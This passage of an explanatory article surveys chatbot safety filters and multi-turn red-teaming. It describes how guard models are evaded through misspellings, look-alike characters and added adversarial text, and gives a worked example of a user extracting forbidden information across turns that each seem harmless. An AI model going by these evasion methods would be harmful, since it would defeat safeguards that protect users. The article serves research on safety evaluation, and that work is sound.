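# Static Safety Filters and Multi-Turn Red-Teaming of Conversational AI

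## What are static safety filters and multi-turn red-team tests?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a conversational interface built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue the text it receives. Developers use both static safety filters and red-teaming to address the harm a chatbot might do. A static safety filter checks the messages that go into or come out of the chatbot, using rules, examples or trained weights that stay fixed while it runs. In red-teaming, testers try to make the chatbot misbehave and record when they succeed. In multi-turn red-teaming, they hold whole conversations with the chatbot and adapt each message to its last reply. Researchers study filters and conversational tests together because harm can build up over a conversation even when a filter checks each message and lets it through.

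### How a chatbot produces a reply

A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply. The model behind a chatbot usually retains nothing between turns. Anthropic, which develops Claude, describes its programming interface as stateless by default, meaning that an application sends the full conversation history with every request. At the tenth turn, the model therefore receives the nine earlier user messages, its nine replies and the new message, and uses them all to generate the tenth reply. A model's context window is the text it can take in at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, chat interfaces can use a rolling window that drops the oldest text first. Here, "conversation", which some papers call a session, means the ordered series of turns available to the chatbot when it replies.

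A filter is a separate program that receives only what the developer passes to it. In a ten-turn conversation, it may receive only the last turn even though the model receives all ten.

Most chatbots also decline some requests without a filter because their developers trained them to. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, sort protective measures by where they act: in the model's training, in the prompt or the generation of the reply, in a separate moderation model, or in an application framework that combines several checks. A trained refusal is stored in the model's weights, so changing it takes more training, whereas developers can rewrite or remove a filter without changing the model.

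Using the two layers together blocks more harmful prompts than using the model alone. In *NeMo Guardrails*, Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo on harmful and helpful prompts. The model alone blocked 93% of the harmful prompts. Adding checks on the input and output raised this to nearly 99%, but the checks also blocked 2% of the helpful requests. The harmful prompts had the highest harm scores in their source, so they were presumably among the easier ones to recognise.

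### Four kinds of filter

**Word lists and patterns.** A program compares the text with a list of forbidden words, or with patterns that also match variant spellings, and blocks or replaces a message that matches. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, found that most detection of offensive language in dialogue systems relied on keywords, generally applied to what the user wrote. They also describe a variant that prevents the model from generating any word sequence on the list. Word lists are fast, and anyone can read the list and see why it stopped a message. But they ignore meaning, so a list containing "kill" will stop both a threat and a question about how to kill a frozen program.

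**Programmed dialogue rules.** NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from the chip maker NVIDIA, sits between the user and the model. Developers write "flows" for it, which are patterns of conversation such as "when the user greets the bot, greet back and ask how they are". To work out which flow applies, the software finds the stored example messages most similar to the user's message and has a language model reduce that message to a short standard paraphrase, called its canonical form. "Hi" and "Wassup?" both become "express greeting". If a flow matches the canonical form, it determines the next step. Otherwise, the language model proposes one. The software then uses a prewritten reply or has the model write one. For example, a developer can write a flow that answers political questions with a polite deflection, and it will apply to any phrasing that the software classifies correctly.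 In the 2023 version, this process took about three times as long as an ordinary reply and cost about three times as much.

**Trained classifiers** are models that have learned from labelled examples to score a text. Perspective API, designed for moderating online comments, returns a probability for each of six categories, including toxicity, insult and threat. OpenAI's Moderation API had eleven categories when *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) compared the two. *Llama Guard* used the highest category score as the overall score. A message scoring 0.02 for hate, 0.10 for violence and 0.71 for self-harm gets 0.71 overall, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 flags it and one with a threshold of 0.8 lets it through. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful messages but also flags more harmless ones. The developer decides what happens after a flag. Dinan and colleagues describe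 a two-stage arrangement in which the bot drafts a reply, a classifier scores the draft, and the user gets a canned response if the classifier flags it.

**Guard models.** A guard model is a full language model that its developers have trained to label messages or conversations as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is the best-known design. Each request to it has four parts:

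- guidelines, meaning numbered categories of harm with a description of what is safe and unsafe in each
- the task, which is to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's
- the conversation
- the format of the answer

Llama Guard then outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. Since a language model assigns a probability to every word it might produce, developers can use the probability of that first word as a score and set a threshold on it, as with a classifier. The policy is part of the input, so developers can rewrite a category in plain language and try the new version without retraining. The moderation services that Inan and colleagues examined each enforced one fixed policy. Inan and colleagues also separated checking user messages from checking chatbot replies, because users mostly ask for information and chatbots mostly supply it, and the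 same subject can be acceptable in one role and harmful in the other.

### How much of the conversation a filter receives

"Static" refers to what stays fixed inside a filter. How much text the filter receives is a separate design choice. A developer can run a word list or a classifier over an entire transcript, although this does little to improve a word list, since whether a word matches doesn't depend on where it appears.

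NeMo Guardrails combines single-message checks with steps that use the wider conversation. The prompt for finding the canonical form includes the current conversation, and NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes dialogue rules as enforcing policies across turns. The toolkit's original moderation prompts contained only one user message for the input check and one reply for the output check. Developers could write custom checks with access to the conversation history.

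Llama Guard has accepted multi-turn conversations from the start, but to build its training data, Inan and colleagues kept only the first human prompt from each conversation in an existing collection and generated new responses. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* includes a template for a later version, Llama Guard 4. The template contains the conversation but limits the verdict to "ONLY THE LAST" message of the user or the chatbot, so earlier turns can only help to interpret that message. Several deployed moderation systems now use conversation context, as *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) notes, though accuracy on whole conversations varies considerably between guard models.

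### Two uses of a curated knowledge base

Some filters consult a curated knowledge base, which people maintain and which may hold things the bot is allowed to say. The strictest version stores finished answers. NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts* explains that where a prewritten message exists, the bot uses its exact wording. A looser version stores approved documents. The software retrieves relevant passages, and the model writes an answer from them. A language model can then check whether the answer follows from the passages. Rebedea and colleagues measured 80% accuracy for this check.

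A store can also hold known harmful examples. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, built at Meta with 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe example prompts, each with a label and a short explanation. When a user's prompt arrives, the software converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. It then finds the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones, and passes all four to a classifier along with the prompt. It includes safe examples because harmless and harmful requests often differ only slightly. A new example takes effect within minutes to hours, while retraining an ordinary classifier takes days to weeks. Somebody still has to notice a new harm and add an example of it, and until then the store is out of date, like any other fixed list.

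### One message through a full set of filters

NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes the order in which a set of filters can act. When a user types a harmless question such as "What is the capital of France?", the input checks run first and can pass, alter, or reject the message. Here the word list finds no match and the guard model returns "safe", so the message goes on unchanged. If the developer has attached a knowledge base, the software then retrieves passages from it. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams* shows a further check that filters those passages before they enter the prompt.

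The dialogue rules come next. The user's message has the canonical form "ask general question". No flow covers it, so the language model proposes the next step, "response for general question". There is no prewritten answer either, so the model writes "The capital of France is Paris." In NVIDIA's demonstration, these dialogue steps took three calls to the language model and 1.79 seconds. A plain "Hello!", which matched a flow with prewritten replies, took one call and 0.48 seconds. If the bot had needed a calculator or a search engine, another check would have governed its use. Finally, the output checks find nothing wrong with the reply and release it.

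Developers have reasons to check both inputs and outputs. An input check catches unsafe content before the model responds. An output check lets the model try to answer a dangerous question safely, and blocks the reply only if it is unsafe. In Meta's internal tests, whose results NVIDIA republishes on its Llama Guard 4 page, input filtering reduced violations more than output filtering did, and also raised the refusal rate more.

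### Red-teaming and its measures

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses "red teaming" for the whole family of methods that probe an AI system for undesirable behaviour. Red teaming began as a way to learn what kinds of weakness a system has, and it increasingly produces numerical results. A test needs a target model (the chatbot being tested), a set of goals (the kinds of failure the tester tries to cause) and a judge (a person, a program or another model that decides whether a reply or conversation counts as a failure).

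The simplest tests use a static test set, a fixed list of prompts or scripted conversations sent to every model. A multi-turn tester, human or machine, chooses each message based on the previous reply. Some testers act as adversaries. Others use a simulated user, a language model instructed to play a person with a given situation, aim and manner, who may not want anything harmful. Both kinds of tester have a query budget, which limits the number of messages, retries and restarts.

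Testers usually report an attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues define it as the fraction of attacks that the judge counts as successful, and they warn that its precise meaning varies both between and within studies. For conversational tests, it makes sense to use the share of goals for which the judge finds at least one failure. Suppose a tester holds four conversations for each of 50 goals, and the judge finds failures in 14 of the 200 conversations, spread over 12 goals. The attack success rate is 12 out of 50, or 24%. Counting by conversation would give 14 out of 200, or 7%, for the same transcripts.

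A filter's false positive rate is the share of harmless messages or conversations that it flags. If the filter on this chatbot checks 1,000 harmless messages and flags 30, its false positive rate is 3%. This rate, too, depends on whether messages or conversations are counted. If each message in a harmless conversation with 20 user messages has a 3% chance of being flagged, the conversation has a 46% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.97²⁰), assuming that the flags are independent. Flags probably cluster on certain topics and users, which would lower the figure for most conversations and raise it for some.

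A filter that seldom flags anything will have a low false positive rate. Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice*, ran several static filters over 652 conversations, half of them harmful. Keyword matching caught 32% of the harmful conversations, and its reported precision implies that it flagged only about 2% of the harmless ones. NeMo Guardrails caught 93% of the harmful conversations, but its precision implies that it also flagged roughly 20% of the harmless ones.

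### Comparing a safeguard with a test

A filter is a safeguard that acts on live traffic and can stop a harmful reply before anyone reads it. A red-team test measures a sample of conversations and protects nobody until someone acts on the result. A company cannot replace one with the other, and comparing them by how much harm they prevent makes no sense.

Both methods reveal failures, however, and can be compared on that basis. A filter leaves a log of the messages it flagged, and a test leaves the transcripts that the judge marked as failures. The coverage of each method is the share of a chatbot's possible failures that it can detect, weighted by frequency or severity where that is known. Coverage can only be estimated, because nobody has a full list of failures. A filter's log omits the harmful messages that the filter missed, and Dinan and colleagues caution that tests can reveal particular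 errors but cannot prove that there are none.

They also give an example on which the two methods may differ. The reply "I agree with you!" is harmless by itself but harmful when it follows a hateful statement. An output filter that receives only the reply has no basis for blocking it, while a judge who reads the exchange will mark a failure. Conversation-level harm is harder still to detect, because no single turn would count as harmful alone, even with message and reply read together. Testers can look for such cases with the chatbot's filters switched on, so that every failure they find is one the filters let through.

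## What do fixed rules and curated knowledge bases fail to recognise?

Filters make many mistakes regardless of conversation length. Word lists, classifiers and stores of approved answers are fixed before the user's message arrives, so even a single message can fall outside what they cover. The user may phrase a familiar harm in an unfamiliar way, raise a harm that nobody listed, or write in slang or a language that the developers did not cover. A stricter filter catches some of these messages, but it also blocks more harmless ones.

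### Paraphrase and indirect wording

People can threaten or insult someone without using an offensive word. Dinan and colleagues tested a public list of offensive words, a dialogue classifier and Perspective API on 500 messages already labelled safe or unsafe. The messages came from conversations in which people had tried to goad a chatbot into saying something offensive. The published percentages imply that 217 of the messages were unsafe. The word list caught 15 of them, Perspective 75 and the classifier 107. Even if no message was caught twice, the three tools together caught only 197, so at least 20 unsafe messages got past all of them.

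Dinan and colleagues also ran the tools on replies from five chatbots: two sizes of BlenderBot, DialoGPT, GPT-2, and Kuki, which relies largely on handwritten rules. Each chatbot replied to 180 unsafe messages. The table gives the percentage of replies that the tools flagged.

| Chatbot | At least one tool | All three tools | Word list | Classifier | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot (small) | 18.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 16.7 | 5.0 |
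| BlenderBot (large) | 28.3 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 26.7 | 17.2 |
| DialoGPT | 44.4 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 42.2 | 17.8 |
| GPT-2 | 40.6 | 3.3 | 6.1 | 37.8 | 11.7 |
| Kuki | 26.7 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 25.6 | 15.0 |

Of GPT-2's 180 replies, 73 were flagged by at least one tool, but only 6 by all three. For DialoGPT, the counts were 80 and 0.

Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions of harm. The classifier's developers trained it to flag remarks that would be out of place in a friendly chat with a stranger, which covers more than toxic language. For example, it flagged a reply in which a chatbot said it preferred whiskey to wine. Dinan and colleagues do not treat the disagreement as a fault in itself, since a reply can be offensive without containing a listed word. But because the tools disagree, a reported figure such as "2% unsafe replies" means little unless we know which tool was used.

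A low count of flagged replies can also have two opposite explanations. When the input came from people deliberately provoking the chatbot, who tended to use subtler language, the share of DialoGPT's replies that at least one tool flagged fell from 44% to 19%. Dinan and colleagues suggest that either the chatbot did not understand the offensive remarks, and so did not respond in kind, or the tools missed the offence in its replies.

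Small changes in spelling can still affect guard models, although these models do not depend on particular words and so should cope better with paraphrase. Chen and colleagues trained a guard model using Llama Guard's method and measured the area under its precision–recall curve, which summarises how well a filter separates harmful from harmless text across all thresholds. A perfect score is 1. The model scored 1.000 on ordinary prompts, 0.811 when the prompts contained typing errors, and 0.697 when similar-looking characters replaced some letters, though a human reader would have understood most of these prompts easily.

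An attacker can also leave the harmful request as it is and add text that misleads the filter. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five guard models, using only harmful examples that all five had caught without the added text. After an automated search had improved the added text, IBM's Granite Guardian 5B let through 93% of the examples on average, and WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, let through 20%. Guard models can therefore differ enormously in robustness to this attack, even on requests that they all catch when unaltered.

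### Harms that nobody listed

*POLY-GUARD* is mostly about the range of harms that a filter covers. Kang and colleagues collected more than 150 policy documents from eight domains, including finance, law, education and human resources, and extracted over 1,000 rules from them. They had language models write messages that broke each rule, and then harmless counterparts. They tested 19 guard models and moderation services on these messages.

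Performance depended heavily on the subject. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught 13% of the harmful examples written for messaging and posting platforms, 0.3% of those about law, and none of those about finance. IBM's Granite Guardian 3B caught 74% in law and 86% in finance. Performance also varied widely between rules within one platform's policy. For Instagram, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity.

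A newer version of a filter does not always cover more. Llama Guard 2 caught 60% of the examples that violated the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, while Llama Guard 4 caught 3%. On Instagram's rules, the series improved from an average F1 score of 0.294 for the first version to 0.605 for the fourth, but the score for hate speech fell from 0.777 for the third version to 0.734 for the fourth.

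A low score here is not necessarily a defect, because the developers of a general moderation service probably never meant it to enforce data protection law. It becomes a problem when a company uses that service to screen a legal or personnel assistant and assumes that "safe" means safe for that job.

Developers can try to cover a missing harm by describing it in the guard model's instructions, since models such as Llama Guard accept a written policy with each request. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests this approach by giving a model a conversation and a policy and asking it to list every rule that the conversation violates. Guard models that accept custom policies were competitive only at the simplest level of the test. Their performance collapsed once rules depended on one another or the policy used an unfamiliar framework. A developer can therefore have some confidence in a simple prohibition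 written in plain language, but less in a policy full of exceptions and cross-references.

### New slang and other languages

Words change their meaning after a filter's developers have finished with it. Dinan and colleagues give "coronavirus" as an example of a word that took on a new cultural meaning. Advice can change too: "Go out and meet your friends" was a sensible suggestion before the Covid-19 pandemic and against the law in most countries during it. A filter with older examples will go on applying the older judgement until somebody updates it. (A static test set ages in the same way.)

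A list of English insults will not catch a Finnish one. It is less certain how much trained models miss in other languages. Dinan and colleagues tested their tools only on English, mostly with annotators in the United States. Chen and colleagues also used English data and warn that their system may do badly in other languages, but they did not measure how badly. Ramnauth and colleagues report that classifiers with fixed categories do not fully cover multilingual content, nuanced harm or implicit bias.

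The evidence on dialect is firmer, and it concerns overblocking. Dinan and colleagues cite a 2019 study of widely used hate-speech datasets, which found that models trained on them could label tweets by self-identified African Americans as offensive up to twice as often as other people's. The word list in Dinan and colleagues' own tests included "twink", a slang word used among gay men, so a filter with that list could block ordinary conversation in LGBTQ+ communities.

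### Catching more harm and blocking harmless talk

Among the three tools from 2021, those that caught more harm also raised more false alarms. Of the 283 harmless messages in the set of 500, the word list wrongly flagged 1, Perspective 16 and the classifier 45. Dinan and colleagues recommend choosing a tool according to its purpose. A developer who wants to keep a chatbot from saying something inappropriate can use the tool that catches the most harm, or combine several. A developer who wants to identify abusive users should prefer the tool with the fewest false alarms, because each false alarm means wrongly labelling someone as abusive.

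The more recent guard models have the same problem. This table shows the percentages of harmful examples missed and harmless examples flagged by six of the systems that Kang and colleagues tested, under the GDPR and under the EU AI Act.

| Guard model or service | GDPR: harm missed | GDPR: harmless flagged | AI Act: harm missed | AI Act: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 9.8 | 81.0 | 27.3 | 79.6 |
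| MD-Judge 2 | 15.1 | 21.3 | 28.5 | 50.7 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 20.0 | 16.7 | 29.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 39.8 | 18.2 | 46.6 | 54.7 |
| OpenAI's newer moderation service | 89.5 | 2.3 | 91.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 96.6 | 0.4 | 96.2 | 14.2 |

Judged only by missed harm, WildGuard was the best system tested on the GDPR examples, but it flagged four in five of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 4 flagged almost nothing, harmful or harmless. Granite Guardian 5B did much better than either, so the trade-off between missing harm and flagging harmless examples is less severe for some models than for others.

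False alarms are probably much rarer in everyday use than in these tests. Kang and colleagues made the harmless examples by changing harmful ones as little as possible, keeping the alarming subject but changing the purpose to something like education or defence. Few real users write such messages. Even so, the AI Act results look odd, because four of the six systems flagged a larger share of the harmless examples than of the harmful ones. That is worse than guessing, possibly because the rewriting made some examples look more suspicious than the originals.

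Across all 19 systems, the most common error was failing to flag harmful content. In the social media domain, their average precision was 0.701 and their average recall was 0.479, so on average they missed just over half of the harmful examples.

### Woebot and Wysa: approved replies to the wrong messages

Curated content may avoid only part of this conflict. If experts have approved every sentence that a bot can produce, the bot cannot produce an offensive one, but it still has to recognise what the user has told it before it can choose a sentence.

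In 2018 the BBC tested two mental health apps rated suitable for children, Woebot and Wysa. According to the BBC's *Child advice chatbots fail to spot sexual abuse*, a tester wrote to each app posing as a 12-year-old who was being forced to have sex. Woebot expressed sympathy and said the message showed how much the user cared about "connection". Wysa said the user seemed to be doing well overall, suggested a psychologist, and showed a cartoon whale with the words "keep swimming". Neither app told the user to seek emergency help.

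The apps did no better with some other subjects. When the tester described self-induced vomiting, Wysa asked what the user was looking forward to. The tester answered "throwing up", and Wysa said it was nice to learn what made the user happy. Woebot replied "Nice job!" to a suggestion that illegal drug use might be acceptable.

Yet in the BBC's tests, both apps recognised messages that suggested self-harm and directed the user to emergency services and helplines. Their makers had prepared for that danger, but apparently not for child abuse described in the words the tester used. The BBC's journalists sent only a handful of messages, so the test gives no failure rate, but it does show how an app can respond to a user when its safeguards omit a category of danger.

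Woebot's chief executive, Alison Darcy, described the app as a self-help programme in a "pre-scripted conversational format". Several of its replies, including "Nice job!", would have been acceptable if sent to a different user.

After the test, Woebot's makers quickly updated the software to account for the BBC's phrases and added a check that users were over 18. Wysa's makers said the app could already handle some situations involving coercive sex and promised an update for others. But these responses came after an outsider had found the gap, and accounting for the phrases in a news report does not cover the many other ways a child might describe abuse.

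### Tessa: a script with a generative feature added

The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) took its chatbot Tessa offline in May 2023. Nearly 70,000 people had used NEDA's human helpline in the previous year, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. Morris (2023) reported in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* that Tessa was withdrawn less than a week after the announcement that it would replace the helpline's staff.

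*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes Tessa as it was originally, a rule-based prevention programme for adult women at risk of an eating disorder. One of the people involved told NPR, the US public radio network, that they knew AI was not ready for these users, "so all of the responses were pre-programmed".

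Cass, the company that ran the software, later changed this. According to Michigan Public (2023), Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, told NPR that a 2022 "systems upgrade" had included an "enhanced question and answer feature", which used generative AI to compose new replies. Rauws said that NEDA's contract covered the change, but NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass had never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it.

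CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice* reports that the advice that ended the project included counting calories. The psychologist Alexis Conason tried the bot and posted screenshots of it recommending "healthy and sustainable" weight loss, as it had to another user. Thompson said that the experts who wrote the script would never have included such content. If both accounts are right, the generative feature probably produced it. Gizmodo noted that outsiders could not tell how many of some 2,500 users had received similar replies.

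The generative feature cannot be blamed for everything. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* quotes an exchange in which a user told Tessa that they hated their appearance and had no friends, and Tessa replied, "Keep on recognising your great qualities!" The article cites this reply, along with the makers' description of a "proprietary AI algorithm", as evidence that Tessa was never truly rule-based. That may be so, but Woebot's replies show that a bot can make the same kind of mistake with a prewritten line.

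The weight-loss advice would also have been difficult for an ordinary filter to catch. For most adults, a suggestion to count calories is unremarkable, and there is no reason to include it in a general list of harms. It was dangerous because of who was asking. NEDA's experts knew that and had kept such advice out of the script, but this protected users only while every reply came from the script.

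### The case for curated content

An advantage of curation is that the people responsible for a scripted bot can read everything it might say before any user does. If a reply turns out to be wrong, a developer can find and rewrite the rule behind it the same day. According to Science Focus' *Rise of the therapy chatbots*, nobody can predict exactly what a generative bot will say, but prewritten answers can also cause harm.

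Scripted bots also tend to be more consistent. Dinan and colleagues gave five chatbots three slightly different wordings of the same offensive statements. For Kuki, the rule-based bot, all three replies received the same sentiment label in 93% of cases, compared with 29% to 57% for the other four. However, a safety classifier that took context into account labelled 75% of Kuki's replies as offensive.

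For emergencies and hate speech, Dinan and colleagues favour having one model recognise the situation and the bot then give a reply written by experts, such as the telephone number of the emergency services. *Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists* describes a similar approach in a recent prototype for people waiting for eating disorder treatment. The bot explains at the start that it is not a crisis service, and if it detects a risk, it gives the user crisis contacts or ends the session. This is surely better than improvising, but it works only if the risk is detected.

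Some rule-based bots reduce that burden by offering buttons instead of free text. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* reports high user satisfaction with JEM, a rule-based bot that teaches people about body image, over its first six months of public use. The paper also notes that controlled trials had shown benefits from Tessa. So a scripted bot can do its intended job well. But Tessa's trials tested a prevention programme, and NEDA was using it to replace a helpline. A satisfaction survey also can't measure how often users needed to say something that had no button.

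Switching to a general-purpose model does not solve the recognition problem either. Axios' *Chatbots unsafe for teen mental health support* (2025) reports that the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and a Stanford Medicine laboratory found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI failed to recognise or respond properly to mental health conditions that affect young people.

### An example library that people can update

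Class-RAG, Meta's moderation system with a library of labelled examples, can still be corrected quickly and relies less on exact phrases. If Woebot's makers had used such a system, adding the BBC's messages to its library might also have helped it recognise abuse that children described in different words.

Chen and colleagues tested how well Class-RAG works when its library is updated. They trained it on one collection of prompts and tested it on a quite different one, I2P++. Both collections came from research on the safety of image generators, so the results may not carry over fully to chat. With its original library, Class-RAG scored only 0.229 on the same scale from 0 to 1. After they added 1,691 mostly harmless examples from I2P++ and one other collection, none of them test prompts, the score rose to 0.791 without any retraining.

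Even a small addition helped. The next figures are averages over plain prompts and eight kinds of altered spelling:

| Examples added | Average score on I2P++ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.235 |
| 212 | 0.501 |
| 425 | 0.554 |
| 850 | 0.577 |
| 1,691 | 0.677 |

The first 212 examples account for more than half of the total gain. A team that discovers a new kind of harm could write or collect that many in a few days.

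An updatable library helps with new slang and newly discovered harms, but only once somebody has noticed them. The added examples came from the same collections as the test prompts, so the experiment only covered gaps that somebody had already identified. Altered spelling also remained a problem. Even with the full library, inserting punctuation marks into words reduced the score on I2P++ from 0.791 to 0.318.

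False alarms may be harder to correct than missed harm. Chen and colleagues swapped the "safe" and "unsafe" labels on every example in the library and removed the explanations. Class-RAG then classified as unsafe 99.5% of the harmless prompts it had previously passed, but changed its verdict on only 12.3% of the harmful prompts. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the safety training of the underlying Llama 3 model, which had memorised what unsafe content looks like. Adding a prohibition through the library is thus far easier than lifting one. The experiment tested whether the library could overturn correct verdicts, and the library might work better against real mistakes. Still, a team that adds safe examples to stop a filter from blocking, say, questions about breast cancer should check that the filter now allows them.

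## How can a conversation do harm when each message looks acceptable?

The failures in the previous section each happened within a single message, so a better filter could have caught them. In some harmful conversations, however, every message is acceptable by itself, yet the user still gets something the chatbot was supposed to withhold or ends up worse off than before.

### A definition and a worked example

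*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, from July 2026, calls this "conversational risk accumulation". Suppose a filter gives each turn tᵢ a risk score g(tᵢ) between 0 and 1, using that turn alone, and flags any turn that reaches a threshold τ. A conversation S shows risk accumulation if it meets three conditions:

- The conversation as a whole violates the policy, written y(S) = 1.
- Every turn's own score stays below the threshold, so max g(tᵢ) < τ.
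- A score G that also uses the earlier turns reaches its own threshold θ at some point, so max G(tᵢ | earlier turns) ≥ θ.

In an invented example, a chatbot answers managers' questions about an anonymous survey that all 400 employees of a company have completed. The policy forbids helping anyone work out who wrote a comment. One manager wants to know who wrote a particular complaint. The history score in the table is 1 divided by the number of employees who could still be the author, and both thresholds are 0.5.

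| Turn | What the manager asks about | Turn's own score | Possible authors | Score using the history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number of survey responses | 0.02 | 400 | 0.003 |
| 2 | The author's office | 0.10 | 80 | 0.013 |
| 3 | The author's department | 0.12 | 20 | 0.050 |
| 4 | Whether the author works part-time | 0.10 | 8 | 0.125 |
| 5 | The wording of a holiday notice | 0.01 | 8 | 0.125 |
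| 6 | The author's length of service | 0.15 | 4 | 0.250 |
| 7 | Whether the author manages anyone | 0.15 | 2 | 0.500 |
| 8 | The author's age group | 0.15 | 1 | 1.000 |

No turn scores above 0.15, so the filter passes all eight. The history score reaches its threshold at turn 7, one turn before the manager can name the author.

Now suppose the manager asks the same questions, each about a different comment. Each turn gets the same score as before, and the total is again 0.80, but each comment's author could still be any of dozens of colleagues. Adding up the turn scores therefore cannot distinguish the two conversations. To do that, a filter would have to track which facts concern the same person.

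Whether a conversation meets the definition depends on the filter. If the filter is a word list that gives almost every turn a score of 0, even a conversation with one plainly dangerous message could count as risk accumulation. "Conversation-level harm" is stricter because it also requires that a careful reader find no single turn harmful. The definition's condition on G is also too easy to meet, since a useless score that returned 1 for every turn would satisfy it. The condition is meaningful only if G must also stay low in harmless conversations. The paper's test data reflect this requirement by matching harmful conversations with harmless ones of the same length and on the same topics.

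The paper offers five types of accumulation as a starting point, because nobody has yet checked that they are mutually exclusive. They mostly concern people trying to get something out of a chatbot, and they leave out some ways an ordinary conversation can go wrong.

### Replies that depend on an earlier message

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have stopped taking their heart medicine because they believe the pills are poisoned, and the chatbot advises them to speak to a doctor. Three turns later the user asks, "I'm right about what I told you, aren't I?" and the chatbot answers, "Yes." A filter that receives only the last turn has no access to the belief the chatbot just confirmed.

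Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, studied a simpler version of this problem, in which a reply such as "I think so" is harmless alone but harmful straight after a hateful message. Their dataset, DiaSafety, has about 11,500 pairs of message and reply, of which 5,181 are unsafe. They kept only replies that seemed safe to annotators when read without the message. Annotators then judged each reply together with its message, though trained classifiers did most of this labelling in two of the five categories of harm.

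Sun and colleagues tested Perspective API and Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, on these pairs. They also trained their own classifier on DiaSafety.

| Detector | Text it received | Unsafe replies caught (%) | Safe replies flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Reply only | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| Detoxify | Message and reply | 58.5 | 39.8 |
| Perspective API | Reply only | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| Perspective API | Message and reply | 62.3 | 45.1 |
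| Classifier trained on DiaSafety | Message and reply | 85.8 | 14.1 |

The low figures for replies alone are partly a result of how Sun and colleagues built the dataset. They had annotators remove replies that were offensive by themselves and used Detoxify to discard those with high toxicity scores. The tests that included the user's message are more informative. In those, both existing tools flagged far more replies, safe and unsafe alike, and Sun and colleagues attribute the improvement to toxic language in the users' messages. A tool that reacts to that language will flag the reply whether the chatbot agrees or objects. The trained classifier did much better, so giving a filter more text helps most when it has been trained to recognize how a reply relates to what came before.

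Each DiaSafety example is a single turn with one user message and one reply, so a filter that scores complete turns would have all the relevant text. The experiment is good evidence against checking replies in isolation, but it did not test harm spread over several turns.

### Why context changed few labels in online comments

A year earlier, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, had found that context made little difference. They gave 250 random comments from Wikipedia discussion pages to two separate groups of annotators. One group read only the comment, while the other also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. The majority label differed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine became toxic with context and four became harmless.

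They then trained classifiers on a larger set of 20,000 comments, half of them labelled with context and half without. Any improvement from giving the classifiers the previous comment was too small for the test to distinguish from chance. For Perspective API, the area under the ROC curve was 79.3 without the previous comment and 81.9 with it, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect separation scores 100. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) describes similar results in earlier research, where people judged toxicity differently when they had the context, but models with access to it did no better and some did worse.

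Most of the same team later studied 10,000 comments from news sites in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021). They found that 94.7% of yes-or-no labels stayed the same when annotators could read the previous comment. This time, context more often made a comment seem less toxic. For example, "Keep the hell out" sounds hostile unless the reader knows that someone had just asked for the title of "that 'hell out' movie".

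Context-dependent comments were so rare that a classifier could ignore context and score almost as well overall. But when Xenos and colleagues looked only at comments whose toxicity rating changed appreciably with context, giving Perspective API the previous comment reduced its error.

The 5.2% figure from 2020 also understates how much context affects toxic comments, which matter most to a filter. Without context, annotators labelled 11 of the 250 comments toxic. With context, four of these became harmless and nine others became toxic, so annotators without context had labelled harmless nine of the 16 comments that were toxic in context. These numbers are tiny, and some labels may have changed only because different people did the labelling. Still, more than half of the comments that are toxic in context can look harmless without it, even when 95% of all labels stay the same, because most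 comments are harmless either way.

Both results can hold because the two projects chose their examples differently. Pavlopoulos and colleagues sampled comments at random and measured how often context mattered. Sun and colleagues said that such cases were rare on Reddit, their main source, so they searched for them with keywords and a classifier. DiaSafety therefore shows how badly existing tools did on context-dependent replies. Neither project estimated how common such replies are in conversations with a modern chatbot. They may be more common there than in public comments, since people ask chatbots for advice and confirmation, but that is a guess.

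*Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) raises a more basic objection to this kind of test. It argues that context is part of what toxicity means, not just another input that might improve a prediction. On that view, labels from annotators who read comments in isolation measure something other than toxicity, and a classifier that scores well against those labels may have learned to ignore context.

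### Harmless pieces that combine

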